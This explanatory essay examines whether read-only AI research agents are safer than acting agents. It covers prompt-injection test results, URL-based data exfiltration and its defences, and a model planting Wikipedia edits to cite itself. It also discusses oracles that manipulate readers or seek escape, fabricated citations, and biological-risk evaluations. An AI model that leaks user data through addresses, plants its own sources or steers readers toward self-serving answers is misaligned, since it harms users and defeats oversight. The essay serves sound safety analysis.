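OpenAI seems to expect people to do much of their research in Work, its acting agent. *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, OpenAI's current guide to choosing between its products, recommends Chat for questions, search and brainstorming, and lists "Research a topic" first among the uses of Work. OpenAI has also made its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, available in Work and Codex, while Chat keeps the models it had. Deep research in Chat may use a model that isn't in Chat's menu, since OpenAI promises the latest models without naming them.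 But if the strongest models reach Work first, people who only want a good report will have a reason to get it there. Deep research in Chat could then lose most of its users even if OpenAI keeps it and never adds write actions.

Some releases have moved back toward read-only access. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI released nine apps that let American clinicians search public sources on medicines, clinical trials and Medicare. All nine are read-only, and none can open a patient's chart. OpenAI had been selling acting agents for more than a year by then, so it chose read-only access even though it had more powerful products to offer.

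## Whether reading the web can be kept free of side effects

Read-only access limits what an agent can change, but the agent can still reveal information through its searches. Suppose a doctor asks about a 34-year-old with a rare enzyme deficiency, and the AI turns the question into a web search. The search changes no records, but it sends a description of the patient outside the hospital. This can reveal part of what is in the patient's chart even if the AI can't open it. How much an agent reveals, and whether its reading changes anything, depends on how it reads the web.

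### Six ways to read

| What the agent reads | What it can send out | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen collection of documents | Nothing | Nothing |
| A cached copy of the web | Nothing that reaches the websites | Nothing on the websites |
| Live pages found by search | Search terms, and which pages it opens | Visitor logs and similar records |
| Any live address | Whatever it can write into an address | Whatever a website does when someone opens that address |
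| Live pages in a browser that clicks and types | Whatever it can type into a form | Anything open to an anonymous visitor, such as a comment or an enquiry |
| A logged-in account | All of these, plus private data from the account | Whatever the account's permissions allow |

(In every row, the AI company itself still receives the user's question.)

For the French trip, a frozen collection might be a set of guidebooks saved in May. The agent could use it to plan walks near Nice, but not to find out about rooms in August. A cached copy is fresher. The AI company's crawler, a program that visits pages and stores them, may have saved a hotel's page last week, and the agent can read that copy without the hotel learning that anyone was interested. If the agent opens the live page, it gets today's text, but the hotel's server records the visit. A visit to the page on wheelchair access also reveals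 something about the traveller to the hotel.

An agent that can open any web address can also write new ones that include the traveller's budget or name. It can send the hotel an enquiry if its browser can click and type. If it has the traveller's login, it can also see past bookings and perhaps cancel them.

The last row combines private data with the power to act, but an agent can have one without the other. A read-only connector to a mailbox gives an agent private mail that it could leak, but doesn't let it change anything in the mailbox. An agent that reads a company's secret files and also browses the live web can therefore do more damage than one that does only one of these, even if it never clicks a button.

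### What the web's own rules promise

Opening a page seems harmless because, under the web's technical rules, it should be. A browser normally requests a page with GET and often submits a form with POST. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2021), issued in its final version as the internet standard RFC 9110 (RFC Editor, 2022), classes GET as "safe" because its defined meaning is "essentially read-only". The client (here, the agent) neither requests nor expects any change on the server, and reasonable use should not cause harm, loss of property or an unusual burden.

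The term "safe" describes what the client asks for, and a server can still do something else. Fielding states that a website may attach side effects, even harmful ones, to a safe request, and that the client is not accountable for them. Most servers add each request to a log, and a full log can make a server fail. Opening an advertisement often charges the advertiser. More seriously, some software for editing websites puts commands into addresses, such as "page?do=delete". The HTTP standard requires the site's owner to disable such a command for GET requests. If the owner forgets, a program that opens every link on the site will delete pages.

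In *Hypertext Transfer Protocol*, an earlier version of the standard, Fielding described the harmlessness of GET as an established "convention", which is still accurate. The hotel server that holds a room during each search breaks the convention if it uses GET. Under the standard, this is the hotel's fault, but the held room is still unavailable to other guests.

The convention works well in practice, partly because crawlers depend on it. Search engines automatically open enormous numbers of addresses, so the owner of a site with dangerous links will probably find out from a crawler long before a research agent arrives. This protects logged-in agents less, because crawlers usually have no account. If a link deletes a page only for authorised editors, a crawler can open it without effect, but an editor's own agent would delete the page.

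Blocking POST requests doesn't neatly separate reading from acting either. A site may use POST for a search that includes personal details, to keep them out of the URL. If the hotel in Nice uses POST for its date search, an agent limited to GET requests can't see the August prices, even though looking them up changes nothing.

### The Wikipedia problem

OpenAI researchers discussed the risks of live web access more than three years before deep research came out. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions with a simple text browser, and the model had to collect quotations from web pages to support its answers. People compared pairs of answers, each shown with its references, and a second model learned to predict which answer they would prefer.

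A system rewarded for finding references that people consider convincing could write such a reference itself. Nakano and colleagues pointed out that a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia and then cite its own edit. Even if no human demonstrator had done this, reinforcement learning would probably reward the behavior if the model happened to try it.

The WebGPT paper considered the risk from its model very low because the model's browser had so few commands. The model could send a search to Bing, follow a link, scroll, go back, find text on a page, quote a passage, or stop. The software ignored anything else it wrote. The model could therefore send only search terms and requests for pages that someone had already linked to, and could not edit Wikipedia directly. But following an existing link can delete a page on a badly designed website, so the argument relies on websites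 following the convention that GET requests, which browsers send when following links, only retrieve information.

The case for WebGPT's safety also relied on the model being weak. Nakano and colleagues accepted that a capable enough system might get around the browser's limits, but WebGPT seemed far from able to do so. They argued that developers should have stronger evidence of safety before giving more capable models web access, even during training. Their suggestions included tripwire tests to help catch early signs of a model exploiting its environment.

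Developers can no longer count on models being too weak to cause side effects. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had caused unintended effects on live websites during internal tests and use, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

The Wikipedia problem also applies more directly to deep research than to WebGPT, the model that prompted it, because deep research was trained with reinforcement learning. The best version of WebGPT imitated people's browsing without reinforcement learning, produced 64 answers to each question, and let the second model choose one. Planting a false reference would not have helped deep research on training tasks with a known answer, but it might have helped on open-ended ones, so it matters that the agent has no way to plant one.

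### Instructions hidden in pages

Other people can also use what an agent reads to harm its user. In a *prompt injection*, someone puts text into a page or message in the hope that an AI will mistake it for instructions. A hotel could hide an instruction on its website for AI readers to recommend it above all other hotels. Before releasing deep research widely, OpenAI identified the risk that a prompt injection might make the agent give a wrong answer or reveal private data, such as an API key (a kind of password for software) that a programmer had included in a question.

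OpenAI built a test with five kinds of attack and ran it on two versions of the model, one without the additional safety training and one with it. For attacks in text, the rates in the system card correspond to these counts:

| What the attack tried to achieve | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|
| An answer such as "hacked" | 8 of 198 (4.04%) | 0 of 197 |
| An answer such as "access granted" | 6 of 192 (3.13%) | 0 of 196 |
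| A random location in the answer | 7 of 200 (3.50%) | 1 of 197 (0.51%) |
| A recommendation for a website | 6 of 197 (3.05%) | 0 of 197 |
| An irrelevant translation | 3 of 199 (1.51%) | 0 of 198 |

Altogether, successes fell from 30 in 986 to one in 985. On a smaller test that included images as well as text, they fell from 18 in 161 to one in 181. The training evidently helped a lot. But all five attacks tried to change the answer rather than steal data, so the results are weak evidence about leaks. OpenAI also expected some real attacks to be more advanced than its tests.

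Even a rate of 0.51% adds up. If an agent reads 100 hostile pages, and each has an independent 0.51% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0051)^{100} \approx 0.40$$

or about 40%. The figure itself is very uncertain, because it comes from a single success. A 95% confidence interval for one success in 197 runs from roughly 0.01% to 2.8%, which would put the chance over 100 pages anywhere between about 1% and 94%.

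Most pages are not hostile. Suppose that one page in 1,000 contains an attack of this kind and a report draws on 100 pages. An attack would then succeed in about one report in 2,000. A single user might never notice one, but a company that produces a million reports would expect about 500 to be affected.

Independence is an optimistic assumption when someone is trying to cause harm, because an attacker who finds the one page in 197 that works can copy it. The attacks in OpenAI's test were also fixed in advance, while a real attacker can keep changing the wording until an attack works.

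### Why the two sets of results don't compare

OpenAI tested its acting agent differently. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports how often the model resisted an attack, and two of the tests were specifically about data theft. For three of the tests, OpenAI also gave results for Operator running on o3:

| Test | ChatGPT agent resisted | Operator with o3 resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or attempted theft, text browser | 99.5% | — |
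| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 80% |
| Theft of data the agent must first fetch, visual browser | 67% | 75% |

The newer agent was better than Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions, but worse at resisting both kinds of theft. In the hardest test, a third of the attacks got the model to fetch private data for the attacker.

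This 33% is about 65 times the 0.51% for deep research, but the ratio doesn't show how much safer the read-only product was. The deep research test measured attempts to change an answer, while the ChatGPT agent test measured attempts to get an agent to fetch and send data. OpenAI also based the visual browser tests on scenarios found in red teaming, where people deliberately look for ways to make a system fail, so those attacks should succeed more often. The two products used different models as well, and OpenAI did not give the number of attacks behind the percentages for ChatGPT agent.

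The closest comparison is between the text browsers. ChatGPT agent's text browser failed in 0.5% of synthetic cases, almost the same as the highest text failure rate for deep research. These results are therefore not good evidence that a read-only agent is harder to fool. To test this, someone could run the same attacks on one model with and without the tools for acting, and record how often private data reached the attacker.

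That experiment would need to include the surrounding defences, because OpenAI tested only the model. For data to leak through an injection, three things have to happen:

$$P(\text{leak}) = P(\text{meets attack}) \times P(\text{obeys} \mid \text{meets}) \times P(\text{data gets out} \mid \text{obeys})$$

The 33% is an estimate of the middle term for one kind of attack. If other software stopped 99% of the data that a fooled agent tried to send, the rate per attack would be 0.33%. ChatGPT agent had several such defences at launch. OpenAI monitored it for injections, turned off ChatGPT's memory, and limited its terminal to GET requests for images and certain data sets. On sensitive sites, such as a bank or mailbox, the agent paused if the user stopped watching.

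The read-only design matters more after an attack succeeds. A fooled deep research agent can cause trouble only through its report and the requests it sends while reading, whereas a fooled acting agent might also buy something or send an email. However, OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent asked the user first in 91% of relevant cases and in every test that involved completing a financial transaction.

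### What an address can carry

A website always receives the URL a visitor requests, and a URL can contain data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker may try to trick a model into opening a URL that includes private information, such as the user's email address. The attacker can then read that information in the website's log. This can happen while the agent loads an image in the background, so the user may see nothing unusual in the conversation.

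OpenAI originally banned deep research from opening made-up web addresses in order to close this route. Later, Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) reported that ChatGPT could leak private email from a connected account while researching the user's inbox. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

OpenAI's newer defence checks the exact address against an index of public addresses, built by a separate crawler that has no access to anyone's conversations or accounts. The agent can open an indexed address automatically. For any other address, the system either tells the agent to try a different site or warns the user and asks for a decision. An address that existed before and independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the same mechanism covers searches and page visits in deep research. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI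 Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* dates the defence's introduction to around August 2025.

OpenAI considered allowing only trusted websites but found this inadequate. Many reputable sites have links that forward visitors elsewhere, so a link to a trusted site can lead to an attacker's. A short list of trusted sites would also produce frequent warnings, which people learn to click through.

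Checking addresses against the index should also make unwanted changes less likely. If a crawler has already opened an address, any damage that an anonymous request to it can cause has probably happened already, and the owner has had a chance to fix the problem.

The check can get in the way of ordinary research, though. To find out what a room costs from August 9 to 16, the agent has to give the hotel those dates, even though they are private. If the dates are part of the web address, the crawler may never have encountered that address, in which case the system can't open it automatically. The user can approve the request, but that interrupts them during a job that was supposed to run unattended.

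Even an agent that only produces a report can leak data through the links in it. When OpenAI described the risk to an API key, it noted that an attacker could get the user, rather than the model, to make the request. A report could contain a link with the key hidden in its address, and the user would send the key by clicking the link to check a source. OpenAI therefore also shows a warning when a person is about to open an unverified link.

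These defences have made attacks harder but have not stopped them. Embrace The Red does not consider the problem solved. The programmer Simon Willison had been impressed by how Anthropic designed Claude's page-fetching tool to prevent leaks, but in 2026 he publicised a flaw that Ayush Paul had found in it.

### Lockdown Mode turns deep research off

OpenAI offers a stricter setting, Lockdown Mode, for people who can't accept this remaining risk. It limits ChatGPT to browsing cached pages, so that no live browsing requests leave OpenAI's network. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June.

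OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists deep research and agent mode among the features this mode disables. ChatGPT also can't fetch images from the web or download files for analysis, though users can still upload files. Users can't let code from Canvas, ChatGPT's writing and coding workspace, connect to the network. OpenAI says it disables some features entirely because it can't give "strong deterministic guarantees" of data safety for them. A deterministic rule blocks a request every time, unlike a trained model, which only usually refuses.

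To protect secrets, then, OpenAI treats its read-only research product like its acting agent. But it designed the restricted mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says that most users don't need it. Others can keep deep research and turn on the restrictions when handling something sensitive.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its advice about connected apps for organisations that use Lockdown Mode. It classes read actions in a trusted app as medium risk, because the app may hold data that an attacker wants, and even read actions in an untrusted app as high risk. This makes sense because a search sends its query to the app, and the app's owner can keep it. Write actions in a trusted app are riskier than read actions there, but OpenAI considers them acceptable with caution if only trusted people can see the result. Writing a note in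 a private folder of a trusted app, for example, may be safer than searching an untrusted one.

Lockdown Mode mainly addresses one of the three conditions for a leak by reducing the chance that data gets out. It does little to stop the agent from encountering injected instructions or following them, so an injection in a cached page or uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. The mode also does not affect network access in Codex, and OpenAI does not guarantee that it stops every leak.

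### What safer reading costs

Frozen collections and cached pages reduce the risk of leaks most, because the agent's reading sends nothing to outside sites. They are less useful when the subject changes quickly. A copy of the web made last month would serve a student of medieval trade almost as well as the live web, but it would lack the company announcement an analyst needs this morning. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* concludes that the setting removes most of what makes ChatGPT's research and agent features useful. That is true of the current product, but much of the loss comes from disabling deep research altogether. An agent that planned and ran fifty searches over cached pages would still be useful for many questions, and OpenAI already has both the agent and the cache.

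For most people, the best compromise is probably to let the agent read live pages only at addresses a crawler has already found. The agent gets current pages but can't fill in forms, and it is hard to hide a secret in an address. It also can't see prices that depend on the user's dates, pages too new for the index, or anything behind a login. Some information can still leak through the agent's search terms and choice of pages.

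Adding a login to an agent that can open any address is much harder to justify on safety grounds, even if the account is read-only. The login can make the report much better, since the agent may reach a paid database or the user's own files. But the combination also gives an attacker data to steal and a way to send it out.

A user can avoid much of this danger by splitting the work into two runs. In the first, the agent searches the live web for hotels and trains without access to any private files. In the second, it has no internet connection and compares the saved results with the traveller's budget and medical letters. An injection from the first run could still distort the recommendation, but the second run could not send the letters anywhere.

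This arrangement removes some of the flexibility that makes these agents good at research. If it turns out during the second run that the traveller needs a hotel with a fridge for medicine, the agent can't go back and look for one. The traveller can search by hand, or start another run that asks about fridges without explaining why. That is a small nuisance for one holiday. But a bank that wants to compare two hundred companies with its own confidential files would have to repeat these extra searches many times, and might well decide to give a single run access to both the web and the files and accept the risk.

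## Whether a report can do harm through its reader

Even if a research run leaks no data and changes nothing, someone may act on its report. If a traveller books the wrong hotel because of the report, the result is much the same as if an agent had booked it. The read-only limit helps prevent this kind of harm only if the reader makes a better decision than the agent would have.

### An answer as a way of acting

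Karnofsky's tool AI would score possible actions and explain the best one to the user. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute Karnofsky was criticising, replied in 2012 that explaining the action was far from trivial. He argued that a programmer has to specify what a good explanation achieves, which means scoring its effect on the user or the world.

If the program tries to make the user's beliefs about the future accurate, it can tell the truth or say something that becomes true because the user believes it. In an example Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that death is certain and near, and the patient despairs and commits suicide. The death makes the prediction accurate and ends the disease at no cost. Rewarding the program for good outcomes instead of accurate beliefs creates a different problem,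 because a false statement may sometimes produce the better outcome.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the answers of a very capable system. If a player asks why a chess program recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Having a person carry out the system's answer adds little protection if that person has to take it on trust.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012) examined methods of controlling oracles and found that even these limited systems present considerable challenges. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke modelled a worst case in which the oracle is extremely intelligent, gets its highest reward for escaping, and has at least one possible answer that would lead its users to release it. Such an oracle will give that answer. They chose this case because a design that is safe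 for this oracle should also be safe for weaker ones.

A system's answers can cause trouble even if it doesn't want to escape. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that if programmers reward an oracle for giving the answer most likely to come true, it may word its answer to make it come true. But someone who asks about future risks usually wants a warning that people can act on to keep it from coming true.

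### Unread answers and very short ones

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two remedies. In the *counterfactual oracle*, the software occasionally erases an answer before anyone sees it. An automatic system then waits for the event, compares it with the erased answer, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. When people do get to read an answer, the oracle receives nothing. Its reward is

$$R = I_E \times S(F, o), \qquad \text{for example } S(F,o) = -(F-o)^2$$

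where $F$ is the true value, $o$ is the oracle's answer, and $I_E$ is 1 if the software erased the answer and 0 otherwise. The oracle can earn a reward only when it has no readers, so it gains nothing by influencing them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Investors reacted to the predictions, so a company's actual profit was 70% of what it would have earned without a prediction, plus 60% of the predicted profit. If the network predicted 6 for a company that would have earned 6 without a prediction, the company earned $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$. The network learned to predict what each company would have earned without a prediction, so its published predictions were wrong.

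An oracle rewarded for accuracy on published predictions would do better to look for a number that confirms itself:

$$o = 0.7 \times 6 + 0.6\,o \quad\Rightarrow\quad o = 10.5$$

It would be exactly right, and its own prediction would have raised the company's profit by 75%.

The other remedy, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe, such as yes and no. Its reward must depend on a single answer, or it could spread a harmful message over several answers that each look harmless. Two oracles can create the same problem. If people trust messages of at most five bits, each oracle has 32 possible answers, but together they have 1,024 possible combinations, which nobody has checked.

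A deep research report is nowhere near this limit. A 5,000-word report carries about 30,000 bits, based on a common estimate of roughly one bit per letter for English.

OpenAI's deep research agent is somewhat closer to the counterfactual oracle, at least in training, because no reader had acted on an answer before OpenAI graded it. But grading open-ended answers against a rubric can reward text for convincing the model that grades it. The counterfactual design also needs a question whose outcome a machine can measure later. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that even "will this medical treatment work" qualifies only if someone tries the treatment after the oracle's answer is erased. "Where should I stay near Nice?" has no such outcome, and the traveller wants an explanation as well as a name.

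These designs guard against an oracle that manipulates people. A deep research agent can also mislead its reader simply by being wrong.

### How often the reports are wrong

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested AI search and deep research products on 303 questions. There were 168 debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and 135 questions from experts in fields including medicine and meteorology. Software split each answer into statements, and an AI judge decided whether any listed source supported each relevant statement.

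*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), by the AI Agent Team at the phone maker OPPO, set 100 detailed tasks and analysed about 1,000 reports. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked only whether the cited web pages exist. It counted a link as invented if the link was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page.

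| Product | Unsupported statements (DeepTRACE) | Accurate citations (DeepTRACE) | Accurate citations (OPPO) | Invented links (Rao) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 66.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 57.1% | 13.3% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 5.3% | not tested |

Perplexity's citations were 58% accurate in one audit and 5% accurate in another. The audits used different questions and sometimes different versions of a product, but that hardly explains so large a gap. The 97.5% is also hard to believe. Perplexity's reports in DeepTRACE averaged about 30 statements and six citations, so at 58% accuracy, three or four citations per report supported their statements. Yet the judge found support for only about one relevant statement in every six reports. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged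 to statements the judge considered irrelevant. Gemini's rate is based on only about three relevant statements per report. On a sample of 100 cases, the judge's decisions about support correlated at only 0.62 with those of human annotators. The ranking, with OpenAI's agent well ahead, is more believable than the exact rates.

Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, against 4.8% for models with ordinary search. The higher figure mostly reflects Google's Gemini agent, which supplied almost three quarters of the deep research links. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share of its links than any of the OpenAI search models in the comparison. Its reports averaged 41 links, so a typical report still had one or two invented links, compared with about 15 in a typical Gemini report.

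Invented links are probably the easiest of these faults to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for checking links, the share of confirmed dead links in their answers fell below 1%. But a working link can still lead to a real paper that doesn't support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) found such citations by biomedical agents, although only 0.7% of the 4,863 citations it checked had made-up identifiers.

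An unsupported claim may still be true. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tested investment reports, could not verify 10–20% of claims from their citations. One report correctly gave $35 billion as the price of Synopsys's takeover of Ansys, but cited a page that had never existed. Another said a British competition inquiry into Amazon ended in February 2024, but the government page it cited gave the date as November 3. An investor might lose quite a lot of money by relying on the wrong date, but might lose nothing from the false citation, because the price was correct.

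Many of the faults arise when an agent assembles its findings. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through AI-Q, a system in which several agents pass information to a coordinator. The coordinator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of the coordinator's errors were made-up content, and the rest were citation mistakes. Better web pages would not fix most of these errors, because the system had lost track of which source each claim came from.

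The best products of late 2026 probably have lower error rates than those measured in 2025, but newer models still overstate what their sources show. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) asked recent models whether earlier papers had already answered a research question. In one test, the models' answers included 38 claims that a supplied paper came close to doing so, and independent checks rejected 26 of them (68%). The sample is small, and the interval around that error rate runs from 38% to 100%. A researcher who believed such a claim might abandon a good idea without anyone noticing the harm.

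### What a report leaves out

Readers can catch a wrong citation by opening it, but opening citations won't show them which studies a report missed. Bencze, Sokolowski and colleagues (2025) measured such omissions in *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*. On May 6, 2025, they asked ChatGPT's deep research to find studies of AI in dental implantology in PubMed, a medical database, while two reviewers ran the same search by hand. The reviewers found 23 relevant studies. ChatGPT found 11 of those and said it had included 13, but the other two did not exist.

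A reader who looked up all 13 references would have caught the two invented ones but would not have learned about the 12 missing studies. The section on recognising implants in X-ray images read as a confident summary of the field, even though it missed seven relevant papers.

ChatGPT took 19 minutes, including the time to check its results, and the reviewers took 13 and 15 hours. The comparison covered one topic and one run, and used the reviewers' own selection as the standard. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) gives reason to be careful with such standards. An AI judge rated only 51% of the references that people had chosen for their own papers as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86–88% of those the best automated systems ranked highly. The same study found that a deep research system recovered about ten times as many of the papers' references as an ordinary search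 did. Someone who doesn't have 13 hours may therefore miss fewer papers by using the agent.

The danger is greater when readers take the report as complete. *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis* describes specialists who asked four AI tools to write a review of oculomics, the study of signs of general illness in the eye. The tools did not consistently include papers the specialists considered landmarks, so the specialists added a list of essential references to the request, which a newcomer to the field could not have written.

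Missing arguments can matter as much as missing papers. On DeepTRACE's debate questions, OpenAI's agent gave only one side 54.7% of the time, and Microsoft's Copilot did so 94.8% of the time. The questions were leading, so a one-sided answer partly responds to what the user asked. But when Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked OpenAI's agent about the same debate with the opposite slant, it argued the opposite side. A reader who starts with a strong opinion could therefore get a well-cited report supporting it, whichever side they take.

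### Whether readers can catch the mistakes

How much protection citations give depends on how often people open them. The audits measured only the reports, so they don't show how often this happens. The companies could use their own logs to count how many links people open before they copy or share a report.

At two minutes per link, checking all 41 links in an average OpenAI report would take 82 minutes, and checking the 113 in an average Gemini report would take almost four hours. *Carnot* (Russo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that verifying an analysis by hand cancels the benefit of automating it. In its example, an analyst asks for the main complaints about a company's products. The system filters reviews by star rating and ignores the written comments, so the report mentions only minor complaints. The analyst cannot tell this from the finished paragraph. The paper's own system,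 also called Carnot, shows the plan and each intermediate result, so the analyst can find the filter and correct it before the analysis is finished.

Most people who check at all will probably check a few links. Suppose a report has 40 cited claims, six of which are wrong, and a reader opens five sources at random. The chance of finding at least one mistake is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{34}{5}}{\binom{40}{5}} \approx 0.58$$

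This is a useful test of whether to trust the report. But if the decision depends on one particular claim, the reader has only a $5/40$, or 12.5%, chance of checking it. Readers can do much better by opening the links for the claims that would change their decision.

A second AI can do some of this work. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, the systems' own checks rejected 21 of the 26 wrong claims, but also three of the 12 correct ones. Omissions are harder for AI checkers to catch, too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested AI checkers on AI-written clinical notes. Those that worked from a list of what a note should contain caught the most omissions but were the worst at detecting invented details, since an invention doesn't make a note less complete. A hospital would need to run a second kind of checker alongside them to catch inventions.

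### Open and hidden persuasion

A correct report can still push its reader toward a choice. In February 2025, OpenAI rated deep research a medium risk for persuasion, noting that it wrote impressive arguments but was too slow and expensive for mass campaigns. That reasoning eases concern about propaganda but barely addresses the risk to a single reader who has asked for a report and intends to follow it.

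AI can be very persuasive when people know it is trying to change their minds. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Hidden persuasion had much less effect in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

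Neither study tested research reports. A report that recommends a course of action and defends it over several pages is closer to open persuasion, which suggests its effect could be large. But readers can also see what the report is arguing for and look for arguments against it.

The weak result for covert persuasion is reassuring mainly on subjects where people already have opinions. A traveller who asks for the best hotel in Nice may have no opinion to change, and may book whichever hotel a prompt injection puts at the top of the list. The same is true of a patient comparing two unfamiliar drugs. Experiments on covert bias in recommendations would be more informative here than more experiments on politics.

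### When the reader is the danger

Leaving a person to act on the report offers no protection if that person wants to cause harm. OpenAI's safety document for deep research gives two examples that need no action by the agent. The agent could combine scattered facts about someone, such as an address and family relationships, into a revealing profile. An outside tester used it to find the communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. OpenAI trained the model to refuse many such requests and blocked some searches.

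Biological weapons are the most serious case. In February 2025, OpenAI concluded that deep research could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and so rated it "medium" on its risk scale. Several tests suggested that OpenAI's models were close to meaningfully helping novices, the threshold for "high".

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having reached "high" and so applied stronger safeguards. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm, but its earlier models had already been near the threshold and this one was somewhat better.

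ChatGPT agent could take actions, but much of the evidence about its risks concerned its reading. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested a version without the usual refusals. On ten difficult questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, the agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5. It did no better than o3 on questions that gained little from combining sources. Seven other experts found it about as good as a specialist on questions about knowledge and laboratory procedure, but weaker on tasks that required operating tools. The samples are small, but the results suggest that the agent would have kept most of the worrying ability even if it could not buy or send things.

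The experts also thought that a novice would still need laboratory skills and judgment. Some of the details the agent gave were wrong, and following them could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for someone with some experience. Errors like these make reports less reliable for honest readers, but they also slow down readers who intend harm, so improving the reports removes some of that protection.

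A randomised trial supports the point about laboratory skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, and help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is better evidence about novices than a written test because it includes the physical work. But a trial of this size can miss a modest effect, and the models were from mid-2025. It also doesn't show how much a trained biologist would gain, though OpenAI said deep research could already help experts.

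### What a human step still adds

Readers who mean no harm have time for second thoughts because they must act on the report themselves, and they may also notice its errors as they act. If a report gives the wrong price for a room, the traveller will see the right one on the hotel's booking page before paying.

A person who acts on a report can also be held responsible for it. Rao and colleagues mention *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which a New York lawyer submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer did not catch the fake decisions, but the court could punish someone, and other lawyers had a reason to check their own briefs.

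This protection weakens as the number of reports grows. If people act on $n$ reports, a share $q$ of them contain an error that would change the decision, and readers catch a share $d$ of those errors, the expected number of bad decisions is

$$n\,q\,(1-d)$$

Suppose $q$ is 10%. Someone who reads ten reports a year and catches 80% of the serious errors will make a bad decision about once every five years. A company using the same read-only agent, whose hurried staff approve 10,000 reports a year and catch 20% of the serious errors, will make 800 bad decisions a year.

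The share of errors that readers catch depends on whether they can check the claims that matter. A train time or a company's reported revenue is easy to look up. A statement that no study has found a certain side effect is much harder to check, because the reader would have to repeat the search. People who rely on a report for such a claim have handed over most of the judgment, even if they make the final decision themselves.

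Whether the reader can undo the decision also matters. A traveller with a refundable booking can reasonably trust a report that is right nine times out of ten, but a patient deciding whether to have an operation should use an equally reliable report only to work out what to ask a doctor.
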